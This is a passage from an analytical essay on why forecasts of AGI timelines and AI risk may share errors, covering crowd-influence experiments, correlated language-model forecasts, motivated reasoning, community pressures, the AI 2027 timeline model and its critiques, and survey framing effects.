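Experimenters can measure how social influence affects a crowd's estimates by asking questions with known answers. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (*How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, 2011) put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12. Each student answered six questions, such as how many murders the Swiss authorities registered in 2006, and gave five successive estimates for each. After each round, they saw the group's average, everyone's individual estimates, or nothing, depending on the question. The experimenters paid them only for accuracy, so they had no reason to conform for its own sake.

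Seeing other people's estimates greatly reduced the spread of answers without significantly improving the group's combined estimate. It also made the participants more confident. The range of answers shifted so that the true value was no longer near the middle but closer to the edge. This is a problem for a government that consults several experts and uses the range of their answers to judge what is possible.

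An identity that Lorenz and colleagues use helps to explain these results. The squared error of a group's average equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their estimates. Suppose three people guess 2030, 2050 and 2070 for something that happens in 2040. Their average is 2050, so the group's squared error is 100, which equals the members' average squared error of 367 minus a variance of 267. The three then hear the average and move to 2045, 2050 and 2055. The group's squared error is still 100, now 117 minus 17. Each person is at least as accurate as before, but the group's average is no more accurate, and the true year now falls outside the range of guesses. Participants in the Zurich experiment must also have become more accurate on average, because the spread of their estimates shrank and the group's error didn't grow.

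Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola reached a more favourable conclusion in 2017. They recruited 1,360 people online to estimate things like the number of sweets in a jar, and gave them two chances to revise. Some worked alone, while others were in networks of 40 and saw the average estimate of the people they were connected to. In decentralised networks everyone had the same number of connections, while in centralised ones one randomly chosen person had far more than anyone else.

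In the decentralised networks, the spread of estimates fell by 43%, much as in Zurich, but the error of the group's average also fell, by 10%. The more accurate participants revised their estimates less, so the average moved toward their estimates. In the centralised networks, the average's error fell by 43% when the central person's estimate pulled the group toward the truth and rose by 19% when it pulled the group away.

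Becker and colleagues argued that the Zurich experiment was too small to detect an improvement of this size. That is plausible, since Lorenz and colleagues saw the group's error fall slightly. But the improvement may not carry over to forecasting. When Becker ran a similar experiment with financial forecasts, individuals became more accurate while the groups converged on their original average.

In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (2022), Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants, including both of these. They found that the effect of influence depends on the first estimates as well as on the network. When a few estimates are absurdly high, they dominate a simple average, and giving one person extra influence tends to help because that person is unlikely to have made one of them. In the Zurich experiment,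 first guesses at the number of murders in Switzerland averaged 838, while the median guess was 170 and the true figure was 198. Without such outliers, equal influence works better. *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence* (2020) similarly argues that open discussion can do better or worse than an exchange of bare numbers, depending on people's first estimates.

Forecasts of AGI have a long tail too, since some people answer with a date centuries away, but surveys usually report medians, which already limit the effect of extreme answers. The centralised networks are probably the best guide to a community in which Cotra's name comes up twice as often as almost anyone else's. For the six people in the table above, deferring to the analyst reduces the error of their average from 11 years to three if AGI arrives in 2042, but increases it from under two years to almost ten if AGI arrives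 in 2055. Unlike the person in the middle of Becker's networks, Cotra didn't get her position at random. She had done more work on the question than nearly all of the people who deferred to her, which is a reason to expect better than chance, but they still adopt any mistakes she makes.

### Language models as forecasters

People can now also defer to AI systems. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked three language models from different companies (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) for probabilities on 568 Metaculus questions that had already resolved. The models' errors had an average pairwise correlation of 0.77, or 0.78 after leaving out questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. All three models also leaned toward "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points.

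By the formula above, three models with a correlation of 0.77 are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters, or 3/(1 + 2 × 0.77). Someone who consults all three learns little more than someone who consults one.

The correlation partly reflects how hard the questions were. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, so an event that surprises everyone gives everyone a similar error. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have a correlation of 1, even if they shared no bias and had never met. Spiro cites a typical correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 among people in a crowd, but the comparison is fair only if both correlations were calculated the same way on similar questions.

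Spiro then looked for signs that the models' errors had spread to human forecasters. For 179 questions open when ChatGPT launched in November 2022, Spiro compared the last Metaculus community prediction before that month with the first one after 1 February 2023. The community had moved toward the models' predictions, but it had also moved toward the truth, as expected when news comes in. After adjusting for movement toward the truth, a ten-point gap between the models and the community was associated with only 0.2 points of extra movement toward the models (95% interval −0.3 to +0.7).

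Spiro found no sign of transmission, but the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size observed. It also covered only the first months of ChatGPT, before any of the three models existed. Metaculus forecasters were far more accurate than the models and had little reason to copy them. We can learn very little from this test about people who ask a chatbot for a timeline in 2026.

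The influence may have run mostly from people to the models. Before ChatGPT, Metaculus forecasters leaned too far toward "yes" on largely the same topics as the models did, with a correlation of 0.87. That correlation covers only five topics, so it is weak evidence, but Spiro's explanation that the models learned human biases from human writing is reasonable. If so, a chatbot that agrees with a popular forecast may just be repeating it.

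### When to defer and what to report

Deferring is still useful, because nobody has time to study every question. A newcomer who ignored all existing work on AGI would probably do worse than one who copied a good source. Deferring to a crowd also helps, even when the crowd is biased. In the AI test example, any of the 100 forecasters who switched to the group's average would cut their typical error by more than a third. Some forecasters go further and treat their peers' future views as a crux, meaning a question whose answer would change their own view.

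Deference causes problems when people report the view they reached by deferring. If all 100 forecasters adopted the average and then answered a new survey, their answers would still be about eight years off, but an outsider would no longer see the disagreement that might have been a reason for caution.

One solution is for people to keep two forecasts, acting on one that takes everyone else's opinion into account and reporting their independent impression separately. Someone might say, "My own median is 2055, after a day's thought, but I plan around 2045 because I trust the analyst." Clarke suggests that people with no view of their own should say whom they are deferring to, and that anyone who asks for a timeline should also ask how the person arrived at it. A few forecasters already state public probabilities close to their independent view to avoid starting a cascade, but unless they say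 so, listeners can't tell which kind of forecast they have heard.

A simple average of independent impressions isn't always better than an average of reported views. If the analyst in the table spent a year on the question and the readers spent a day each, the analyst should get more than a sixth of the weight. A listener who has the separate impressions can decide how much more to give, but can't recover those impressions once the readers have blended the analyst's forecast into their own.

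The two forecasts are also hard to keep apart, because a number mentioned by someone respected tends to stay in people's minds. Independent impressions can also draw on other people's arguments, since accepting an argument because it is convincing is not deference as Clarke uses the term. A hundred people who carefully read the same report and are persuaded by it can therefore all give honest independent impressions that contain the same mistake.

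## Hopes, loyalties and interests

Many forecasters want a particular answer because their hopes, friendships, salaries or reputations depend on it. This can lead to motivated reasoning, which means judging evidence more leniently when it supports a conclusion one would like to reach. People can do this without being dishonest.

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI by 2040 a 50% chance, then reads ten equally strong studies. Five double the odds and five halve them, so a fair reader would stay at 50%. But every study has some flaw, and this forecaster looks harder for flaws in the unwelcome studies, the ones that halve the odds, and discards two. The remaining five doublings and three halvings bring the odds to 4 to 1, or 80%. Both objections may be sound, but the forecast is biased because the forecaster didn't check the other five studies as carefully.

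Different motives predict different errors:

| Motive | Who is likely to have it | Predicted error |
|---|---|---|
| Hope | People who expect AI to cure disease or ageing | Dates too early, risk too low |
| Fear | People who already worry about AI | Dates too early, risk too high |
| Loyalty | Members of any close group | Toward whatever the group thinks |
| Funding and careers | Safety organisations and their staff | Risk too high, dates soon enough to matter |
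| Commercial gain | AI companies and their investors | Dates too early, risk in either direction |
| Professional pride | People who have publicly dismissed AGI | Dates too late, risk too low |

Hope and fear both lead people to forecast early dates, so you can't tell from an early date which of them influenced the forecast, or whether either did. The early date may also be correct.

### Hoping to live long enough

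According to the Maes–Garreau law, people expect exciting technologies to arrive just before they die. Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired*, proposed it in 2007. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* traces the idea to Pattie Maes of MIT, who collected public predictions that people would upload their minds to computers. Maes reportedly found that each date matched the year the forecaster would turn 70, but nobody kept the data.

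Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tested the law on human-level AI. They had 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave some kind of date. For 55 of these, they could estimate when the forecaster would die. Only 12 of the 55 dates (22%) fell within five years of the expected death. If the gaps were spread evenly from 30 years before death to 30 years after it, chance alone would put about nine of the 55 that close.

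AI Impacts also tested the law using the forecasters' ages. If everyone followed the law, a 30-year-old would put AI more than 25 years further away than a 60-year-old would, and the correlation between age and predicted waiting time would be close to −1. The actual correlation was −0.017, so age explained almost none of the variation.

These results count against only one kind of wishful thinking. Neither test would detect a bias that led everyone who longs for AI to predict it ten years too early, regardless of age. Maes could still have been right about forecasts of uploading, since uploading offers a more direct escape from death than human-level AI does.

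AI Impacts also suggests testing whether people who expect AI to be good for society expect it sooner. They would expect it sooner if hope biases forecasts and later if fear does, so the two effects could cancel out in a mixed sample. People who expect AI soon may also have a sensible reason to be pessimistic, since little time would remain to make it safe.

### Always twenty years away

Forecasters have a motive to predict that AI will arrive in about twenty years. That is soon enough to make their work look important, and far enough away that nobody will prove them wrong before they retire. This motive would pull forecasts toward twenty years, so that someone who privately expects AI in five years says fifteen and someone who expects it in sixty says twenty-five.

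Armstrong and Sotala found that 34 of the 95 dates (36%) were 16 to 25 years ahead. The pattern looked much the same for the 62 predictions by experts, the 33 by non-experts and the 15 that had already failed. They concluded that experts seemed to add nothing and that recent predictions could well contain the same errors as old ones.

Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts was based on a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that the column they had used recorded how someone reached a prediction, not whether that person was an expert. An expert who gave a model or an argument was counted as a non-expert. Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks each appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that it was a mistake, but Sarma and colleagues were still repeating the finding in 2026.

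Armstrong then redid the analysis by occupation:

| Group | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The clustering is strongest among the people with the most invested in AGI, which fits the suggested motive, but there are very few data. The percentages are consistent with a total of 58 predictions, only 13 of them by AGI researchers, so moving a single prediction would change that group's figure by about eight points. Some people appear several times. Armstrong's *AI timeline predictions* (2012) also says that reducing each statement to one year took a good deal of judgement, such as deciding whether "during this century" meant a range or a deadline.

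Even a real cluster could arise without bias. A forecaster who sees a 3.4% chance of success each year will give a median of 20 years away, and will give the same answer twenty years later if nothing has happened. At that rate, the chance of no success in sixty years is one in eight. A long wait should make the forecaster doubt the 3.4%, but it doesn't make the original answer unreasonable. Convenient dates can also be right. Someone who put AI 16 to 25 years away in 2010 was predicting 2026–2035, a range that includes the recent Metaculus date for AGI.

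### Belief as a sign of membership

People in a close group also treat a colleague's forecast as a sign of which side that person is on. Members keep everyone's trust by giving the usual number and have to explain themselves if they give a very different one. This pushes risk estimates up in a safety institute and down in a department that considers the subject silly.

Most of the evidence for this is personal testimony. One forecaster, who puts the chance of AI doom at around 10%, has described social pressure to accept the arguments for much higher estimates, and noted that people who move to the San Francisco Bay Area often become more worried. The forecaster had also been involved in a rationality camp that took young people away from their normal lives, and thought the separation made them more receptive to unusual ideas, true or false.

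A commenter replied that AI catastrophe sounds like science fiction, so people need time and company to take it seriously, and that the pressure to dismiss it in the wider world is stronger. People who move to the Bay Area also meet engineers with new information, and many probably move because they are already worried. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to record people's forecasts before they moved and compare them with those of similar people who stayed, which no study appears to have done.

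The same forecaster worried that a small, clever community had spent years developing arguments for danger while no comparable group had developed the arguments against it, so newcomers would find the case for danger stronger than it is. The commenter answered that both sides had received a lot of effort, though the work on the arguments against danger was shallower, and that extra work matters less once people have found most of the good arguments.

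Loyalty can also lead people to withhold evidence of danger. Some safety researchers don't publish their best reasons for expecting AGI soon, because publishing them might help someone build it. Outsiders who judge by the published arguments would then expect AGI later than they should.

Forecasters may also exaggerate if they expect listeners to discount their estimates. Another commenter described marking down AI specialists' high estimates to allow for community bias, ending up near 5%. If everyone halved the specialists' numbers, a specialist who believed 40% would have to say 80% to be understood correctly. The commenter saw this as an incentive to exaggerate. Someone else agreed that the incentive could exist but saw no sign of anyone acting on it.

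Ahmed and colleagues (2024) give the fullest account of AI safety as a community in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*. They describe four activities that reinforce one another: online forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. Their example is a computer science student who joins a reading group, finds the forums, chooses a career in AI risk and then spends evenings reading the community's research. By then, the student's friends, job and beliefs about AI all come from that community. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* similarly suggests that by building an intellectual world outside universities, safety researchers escaped some of academia's problems but perhaps also lost some of its strengths.

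A shared view could survive without much outside criticism in a field that has its own journals, careers and prizes. Climate science has these too, so their presence alone doesn't show bias. The risk is larger in a young field, where the people who make, review and fund the forecasts may all know one another.

### Who pays for research on catastrophe

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) criticise what they call the "techno-utopian approach" to existential risk. Its followers believe that a technologically advanced future could contain enormous value, that failing to reach it would be an existential catastrophe, and that preventing that failure is an overwhelming moral duty. Cremer and Kemp argue that few people share these values, and that a handful of very rich donors support the field. By December 2021, Open Philanthropy alone had granted $196 million for work on potential risks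 from AI, though not all of it concerned existential risk.

An organisation that depends on such grants has a reason to find the risk large. But funders who believe in the risk would support people who agree with them even if money never changed anyone's mind. A better test would follow the same people as their funding changed. The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022 offered a chance to do this, because it ended a fund that had backed many of these projects. If the grants had been inflating the grantees' forecasts of the risk, the grantees should have become less worried afterwards. But ChatGPT came out the same month and gave everyone another reason to change their minds, which makes the effect of losing the funding hard to isolate.

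Cremer and Kemp also suspect that hope affects what the field considers possible. Its members often favour banning dangerous biological research, yet the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* recommends research into aligned AGI instead of delaying or stopping AGI. Cremer and Kemp suggest that this may be about "desire, not tractability", since AI, unlike the biological experiments, is central to the utopian vision. If so, the field would overestimate how inevitable AGI is and expect it too early. This no longer describes the whole field, because Yudkowsky and others now argue for an indefinite pause.

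Replies to the paper were mixed. One critic saw nothing troubling in unusual values, because people who care about the far future naturally specialise in it, while people with other values dominate other fields. Another argued that many moral outlooks lead to similar conclusions about existential risk. Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that an unrepresentative view can still be correct. Unusual values also have a more direct effect on which outcomes people count as a catastrophe than on when they expect AGI.

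The reception of Cremer and Kemp's paper is better evidence of pressure within the field than the paper itself. Cremer's *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics* (2021) says that some reviewers, often senior scholars, tried to stop publication because they feared that effective altruist funders would withdraw support. By Cremer's account, the paper had more than 20 reviewers, and those who identified most with effective altruism reacted worst. Cremer and Kemp both worked at institutes in this field, so they had something to lose by publishing it.

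Funders replied publicly that they wouldn't hold such criticism against anyone, and some offered to pay for more of it. Cremer had already written of the fears, "We don't know if these concerns are warranted." Even unfounded fear can keep critics quiet, which makes the field look more united than it is. A commenter explained the hostile reaction differently, saying that the paper covered too much and often asserted its case instead of arguing it. Both explanations could be true, but this is one account of one paper, and we can't tell from it how many others went unpublished.

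### A shared ancestry for optimists and pessimists

*The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Timnit Gebru's research institute DAIR, introduces a 2024 paper by Gebru, an AI ethicist, and the philosopher Émile Torres. They argue that the drive to build AGI grew out of a group of related ideologies with roots in eugenics. The acronym TESCREAL covers seven of them, including transhumanism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They also accuse the movement of using the language of safety to avoid accountability.

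Many company leaders and many of their most pessimistic opponents say that AGI is near. Torres, in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, argues that the two camps have common origins. Common origins are little evidence of whether the early dates are correct, but if both camps inherited those dates from the same circle, their agreement deserves less weight than it seems to.

In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, Brennan asks whether the label is informative. It covers both Yudkowsky, who expects AGI built with current knowledge to wipe out humanity, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who wants AI to advance faster, so it doesn't help predict what someone thinks about the danger. It might still predict early timelines, but nobody seems to have compared the timelines of people it covers with those of others who know as much about AI.

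### AI companies

A company that says AGI is close can raise money and recruit staff more easily, so it has a commercial incentive to forecast early dates. Sarma and colleagues describe several cases in which companies made existing systems look better than they might have in a neutral test. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The contributing mathematicians learned this only when OpenAI announced its o3 model's results. The version of a model that Meta submitted to a public leaderboard was specially tuned and differed substantially from the one it released. Independent tests often give much lower scores than developers report.

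These cases are about current abilities, which outsiders can eventually check. Forecasts of AGI leave more room for exaggeration, but exaggeration in them is much harder to measure.

People who aren't selling AI can also overestimate it. In a 2025 trial that Sarma and colleagues cite, experienced programmers were 19% slower with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. The tools are long out of date, so the 19% slowdown is weak evidence about current AI. The 39-point gap is still a reason to be careful with even honest employees' impressions of how much AI speeds up their work.

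A financial stake can also make forecasts more accurate. A company that builds expensive data centres for a boom that never comes will lose a lot of money, so Sarma and colleagues treat large investments as informed bets. The argument works best for investors who risk their own money. An executive who raises other people's money can benefit from a bold forecast long before anyone finds out whether it was right.

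Commercial motives don't help much in detecting bias in forecasts of danger, because they could push estimates either way. Warning of catastrophe could make a product sound powerful, and reassurance could keep regulators away, so neither a high nor a low estimate is evidence of self-interest.

### Academic critics and superforecasters

Academics who have called AGI a fantasy have a reputation to protect, which would bias them toward late dates and low estimates of catastrophic risk. This bias may be hard to see in collections of predictions. Armstrong notes that people in the early days of computing often declared AI impossible, but graphs of timelines omit them because they gave no date. The surviving early predictions therefore make the profession look more uniformly optimistic than it was.

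Academics have incentives to find problems as well. A paper about a new danger can attract attention and justify more research, and critics who study present-day harms compete with safety researchers for money and public concern. A critic's history can matter too. Torres was a longtermist before turning against the movement, and so has both inside knowledge and a personal reason to judge it harshly. These influences are plausible, but there is even less data on them than on safety researchers' motives, perhaps because fewer people have looked.

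Superforecasters usually have less at stake in AI, but they have a reputation for accuracy to protect. Most of them earned it on questions where dramatic change is rare, and they may take pride in not getting carried away. Both would lead them to forecast late dates and low risks. In the XPT, they gave lower risks than the specialists. In LEAP, however, the median superforecaster expected AGI slightly earlier than the median expert did, which is hard to explain by a general reluctance to predict big changes.

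Nobody would be left to score a correct forecast of extinction, so someone who cared only about their score should always answer 0%, whatever they believed. Superforecasters don't answer 0%, so their scores can't be all they care about, but this incentive could still push their estimates down.

### The comparison with millenarian movements

Millenarian movements expect the world as we know it to end soon, usually through a catastrophe, a paradise or both. Critics of AI forecasts have noticed a resemblance to these movements, and "the Rapture of the Nerds" is a common joke about people who expect AI to save them from death. Both groups can have committed members, admired leaders and a predicted date that seems to keep being pushed back.

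A commenter on Armstrong's 2012 post turned this into a case for ignoring arguments about superhuman AI altogether. The commenter had looked for other predictions that had long remained a few decades from fulfilment, and the only obvious examples they found were the Second Coming and similar religious prophecies. Someone else objected that AI could just as well be grouped with forecasts of space travel, energy or neuroscience, and that people tend to choose the comparison that gives the answer they already expect. The first commenter replied that forecasts of space travel had converged as rockets improved, while AI forecasts had not. Others suggested comparing AI with nuclear fusion, which always seems to be 30 to 50 years away.

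By the commenter's standard, AI now resembles the rockets more than it did then. Between 2020 and early 2026, the Metaculus date moved almost four decades earlier, and outsiders could see some of the reasons. On MMLU, a test of expert knowledge in 57 subjects, GPT-3 scored about 43% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86% in 2023. Believers and sceptics can both check intermediate results like these, which religious prophecies don't offer, but the results don't prove that AGI will arrive on any given date.

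The comparison with millenarian movements also fails because those movements usually promise to save their members, whereas in Yudkowsky's forecast everybody dies. And concern about AI extends well beyond the community. Even among ESPAI respondents who had thought little about the subject, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5%.

Postponing the date is a more awkward similarity, because a sceptic could compare it with a preacher recalculating the end of the world. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of the *AI 2027* scenario, moved his AGI estimate from about 2027 to about 2030 in late 2025. But he made the change before the original date had passed, and it did some damage to the scenario's reputation. Someone who only wanted to keep followers loyal would have had little reason to revise the date so early.

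In 2025 a LessWrong member proposed that if doom still seems just a few years away in 2028, the community should consider calming down and asking whether old emotional wounds have led members to amplify the most frightening forecasts. A commenter asked whether anyone would blame childhood trauma for the same failed forecast if it came from an outsider who had never heard of LessWrong. Simpler explanations, such as a bad assumption about the speed of research, should come first because they are easier to test. The 2028 deadline is still useful without the psychology, since people who adopt it decide in advance what would change their minds.

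## Shared assumptions and the wording of questions

Forecasters with different motives who have never heard one another's forecasts can still make the same mistake, because they start from the same assumption or answer the same question. A shared assumption is hard for a group to notice because nobody in the group argues about it.

### Reference classes

A reference class is a set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar to the present one. Some forecasters see AI as one more technology and compare it with electricity, aircraft and computers, none of which caused human extinction. Others see it as the arrival of a more intelligent species and compare it with the spread of modern humans into Europe and Asia, after which the Neanderthals died out.

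A toy calculation shows how much the estimate depends on the choice of reference class. If something has happened *s* times in *n* cases, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of it happening next time at (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). If the first class contains 20 major technologies and no extinctions, the rule gives 1/22, or 4.5%. If the second contains four other human species, all of which died out, it gives 5/6, or 83%.

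Most people would give both classes some weight. Someone who gives the technologies 80% of the weight and the species 20% gets a risk of 20%. Changing the weights to 90% and 10% lowers the risk to 12%. Finding another 20 harmless technologies lowers it only from 20% to 19%, so research within a class matters much less here than the choice between classes.

Counting cases can't settle that choice. No forecaster could have observed a technology that wiped out humanity, so the first class would contain no extinctions even if technologies were very dangerous. The problem with the second class is that nobody designed the Neanderthals' competitors to be useful to Neanderthals, whereas companies train and test AI systems before releasing them. The two camps in an adversarial study described in the next section also drew on different reference classes.

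Forecasters can agree about AI progress over the next few years and still disagree about what it implies for the longer term. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* explains that people with long timelines may still expect fast progress on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, if they think benchmarks are poor evidence about human-level AI. This was a crucial difference between Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, whose median for AGI was then around 2031, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who had argued for timelines of several decades. When scores rise, forecasters who trust benchmarks will all move their dates earlier, and they will all be wrong if that trust is misplaced.

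### The AI 2027 timeline model

A quantitative model can spread assumptions widely, because many people remember the date it predicts and few check the inputs. *AI 2027* came out in April 2025 with a model of when a leading company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, much faster and more cheaply. Almost a million people visited its website within weeks.

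The simpler of the model's two versions extends a trend measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR's 80% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which an AI system succeeds 80% of the time. The calculation has four main steps:

1. Start from a horizon of 15 minutes in early 2025.
2. Assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months.
3. Choose whether later doublings take the same time or get faster. In the faster case, which received 45% of the weight, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.
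4. Choose the horizon that a superhuman coder needs. Nikola Jurkovic, one of the two main forecasters, chose 1.5 months, and Lifland chose ten years.

At 2,000 working hours a year, Jurkovic's requirement is about 10 doublings away and Lifland's about 16. If each doubling is shorter than the last by a fraction *a*, *n* doublings take 4.5 × (1 − (1 − *a*)ⁿ)/*a* months. The table shows the results before adjusting for AI speeding up its own development.

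| Time saved on each successive doubling | Months to a 1.5-month horizon | Months to a ten-year horizon | Months to an infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 73 | Never |
| 5% | 36 | 51 | 90 |
| 10% | 29 | 37 | 45 |
| 15% | 24 | 28 | 30 |

With steady doubling, Lifland's much stricter requirement delays the superhuman coder by 28 months. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the delay is only eight months. Assuming that doublings speed up therefore greatly reduces the effect of a large disagreement between the forecasters. The first doubling time also matters a great deal, because every number in the table is proportional to it, and the forecasters' 80% interval for it ran from 2.5 to 9 months.

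The model then allows for AI speeding up AI research, which brings all these dates forward, including those for steady doubling.

titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, objected that the forecasters had treated the 10% as certain and hardly justified it. titotal, a computational physicist who writes under that name, fitted two faster-than-exponential curves to METR's 11 data points. They fitted about equally well, but by 2030 one predicted an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. The data could not show which was right, so the forecasters' judgement had to.

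The model's starting point also had surprisingly little influence. At 10%, the curve reaches infinity after 45 months whether the horizon starts at 15 minutes or a nanosecond. When titotal ran the model backwards, it implied that AI research in 2022 had gone about 0.6 times as fast as it would have without any help from AI, which makes no sense.

In *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, the forecasters agreed that the backward result came from a bug. The model was supposed to start with AI speeding up research by a factor of 1.1 and end with a factor of 8.5. Halfway through, it used 3.06 instead of the intended 1.87. Fixing this moved the median date nine months later. This fix, together with corrections prompted by another critic, Peter Johnson, and a few the forecasters made on their own, moved Lifland's median from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman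 coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.

They kept the accelerating curve and said they should have given it more than 45%. They argued that an AI system that beats people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which steady doubling never reaches, and that later doublings should be easier because planning and correcting mistakes help with every long task. They also said that anyone who lowers the starting point should lengthen the first doubling time, because the ease of doubling depends on how capable the AI already is.

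Their arguments make some eventual acceleration plausible, but they don't show when it starts or how strong it is. Lifland's intuition was that it would become substantial at horizons of weeks to months, and that the model's curve was too aggressive at shorter horizons. The forecasters also defended modelling in general, arguing that an imperfect model plus intuition is better than intuition alone. That is reasonable for the people who build the model and know its weak points, but readers who had simply adopted its date had a forecast affected by the nine-month bug.

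The project has since revised its forecasts several times:

- In December 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the earlier model had, largely because it assumed less help from AI before that point.
- In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, reported that Kokotajlo's median for automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Kokotajlo had shortened the current doubling time from 5.5 months to four, and cut the required horizon from three years to one after being impressed by the model Claude Opus 4.6.
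- In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, wrote that the time-horizon method had "huge weaknesses", including disagreement about the accelerating curve. They now preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers.
- In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that an AI system better than the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. METR had estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly thanks to AI.

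The forecasters moved their dates both earlier and later, which suggests they were not only defending 2027. The latest forecast uses different evidence from the first model, so it could prove right without showing that the first model was right. AI progress has run at about 65–75% of the scenario's pace, according to Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026).

But some of the inputs are personal judgements. The cut in the required horizon from three years to one, which removes about 1.6 doublings, or six months at Kokotajlo's new rate, rested on an impression of one AI model. The scenario's date also came from personal judgement. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland says that the scenario's timeline was similar to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. Anyone who counts the scenario and Kokotajlo's forecast as separate evidence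 is therefore counting much of the same judgement twice.

### Risk that is high now and low later

Forecasts of the long-term future depend on assumptions that are even harder to check. Many longtermists believe that humanity is living through a "time of perils", when existential risk is unusually high, and that the risk will become very low if we survive. In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord puts the risk over the next hundred years at about one in six and expects a much safer period afterwards.

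The philosopher David Thorstad has pointed out that much of the case for reducing existential risk depends on the second half of this belief. Suppose the risk is 20% in every century, forever. The expected number of centuries that humanity survives is then 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ and so on, which adds up to four. Halving the risk in this century alone raises the total to 4.5. With a constant 2% risk, halving it this century would raise the total from 49 to 49.5. The gain is half a century in both cases, and even eliminating this century's risk would add only one century.

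The result changes if the risk falls after this century:

| Risk in each later century | Expected centuries if this century's risk is 20% | Expected centuries if it is 10% | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| 1% | 80 | 90 | 10 |
| 0.01% | 8,000 | 9,000 | 1,000 |

The estimate of today's risk is the same in every row, but the gain from halving that risk differs by a factor of 2,000. People who disagree about whether today's risk is 10% or 20% may all share an assumption that affects the gain far more than their disagreement does.

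Thorstad doubts that the usual reasons for expecting such a fall in risk are strong enough. Settling other planets might protect humanity from an asteroid, but probably not from a hostile AI. Richer societies may spend more on safety, but that doesn't show that the risk will fall by a factor of a thousand or more, or that it will fall soon. People might become wiser, but there is little evidence that this will happen quickly enough. If the risk stays at 20% per century for ten centuries, rather than one, before falling to 0.01% per century, halving this century's risk gains about 135 expected centuries instead of 1,000.

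One reply is that aligned superintelligent AI could end the time of perils by protecting humanity from other dangers. Such an AI would work faster than the mechanisms Thorstad criticises, but the reply replaces one uncertain forecast with another, and the people who find it convincing tend to expect superintelligence already.

Another reply is that nobody needs to be confident that the risk will fall. Someone who gives the bottom row of the table a 1% chance and the top row 99% still gets an expected gain of 10.5 centuries, 21 times the gain under constant risk. The arithmetic is correct, but almost all of that gain comes from the 1% chance, for which nobody has good data. Reducing the risk could also be worth a great deal just for the people alive today, and that argument requires no assumption about later centuries.

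### Tasks or occupations, years or probabilities

A survey can create a shared error by itself if everyone reacts to its wording in the same way. A framing effect is a change in answers caused by how a question is worded when its content is the same. The 2023 ESPAI's date of 2047 was for a 50% chance that machines can do every *task* better and more cheaply than people. When the survey asked other researchers about every *occupation* instead, Grace and colleagues found a 50% chance only by 2116. The earlier surveys had similar gaps:

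| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

An occupation seems to consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. But the questions about tasks and occupations also differed in other ways. Only people answering about tasks were told to assume that no major disruption would hold back science. People answering about occupations first forecast the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a difficult job could easily make full automation seem further away. Some people may also have imagined companies actually replacing everyone, although the question was only about whether they could. Because these differences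 occurred together, the survey can't show which of them caused the gap between the two sets of forecasts.

The survey also split respondents by how it asked them about timing. Half estimated how many years it would take for each milestone to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened, and half estimated the probability that it would happen within fixed numbers of years. For machines that can do every task, the first method gave a 50% chance in 17 years and the second in 34. The published forecast, which weights the two methods equally, is 2047. It would have been about 2040 using only the first method and about 2057 using only the second.

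The raw answers show the same effect. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports that the median person asked when the chance would reach 50% said in 20 years, while the median person asked for the chance at 20 years said 30%.

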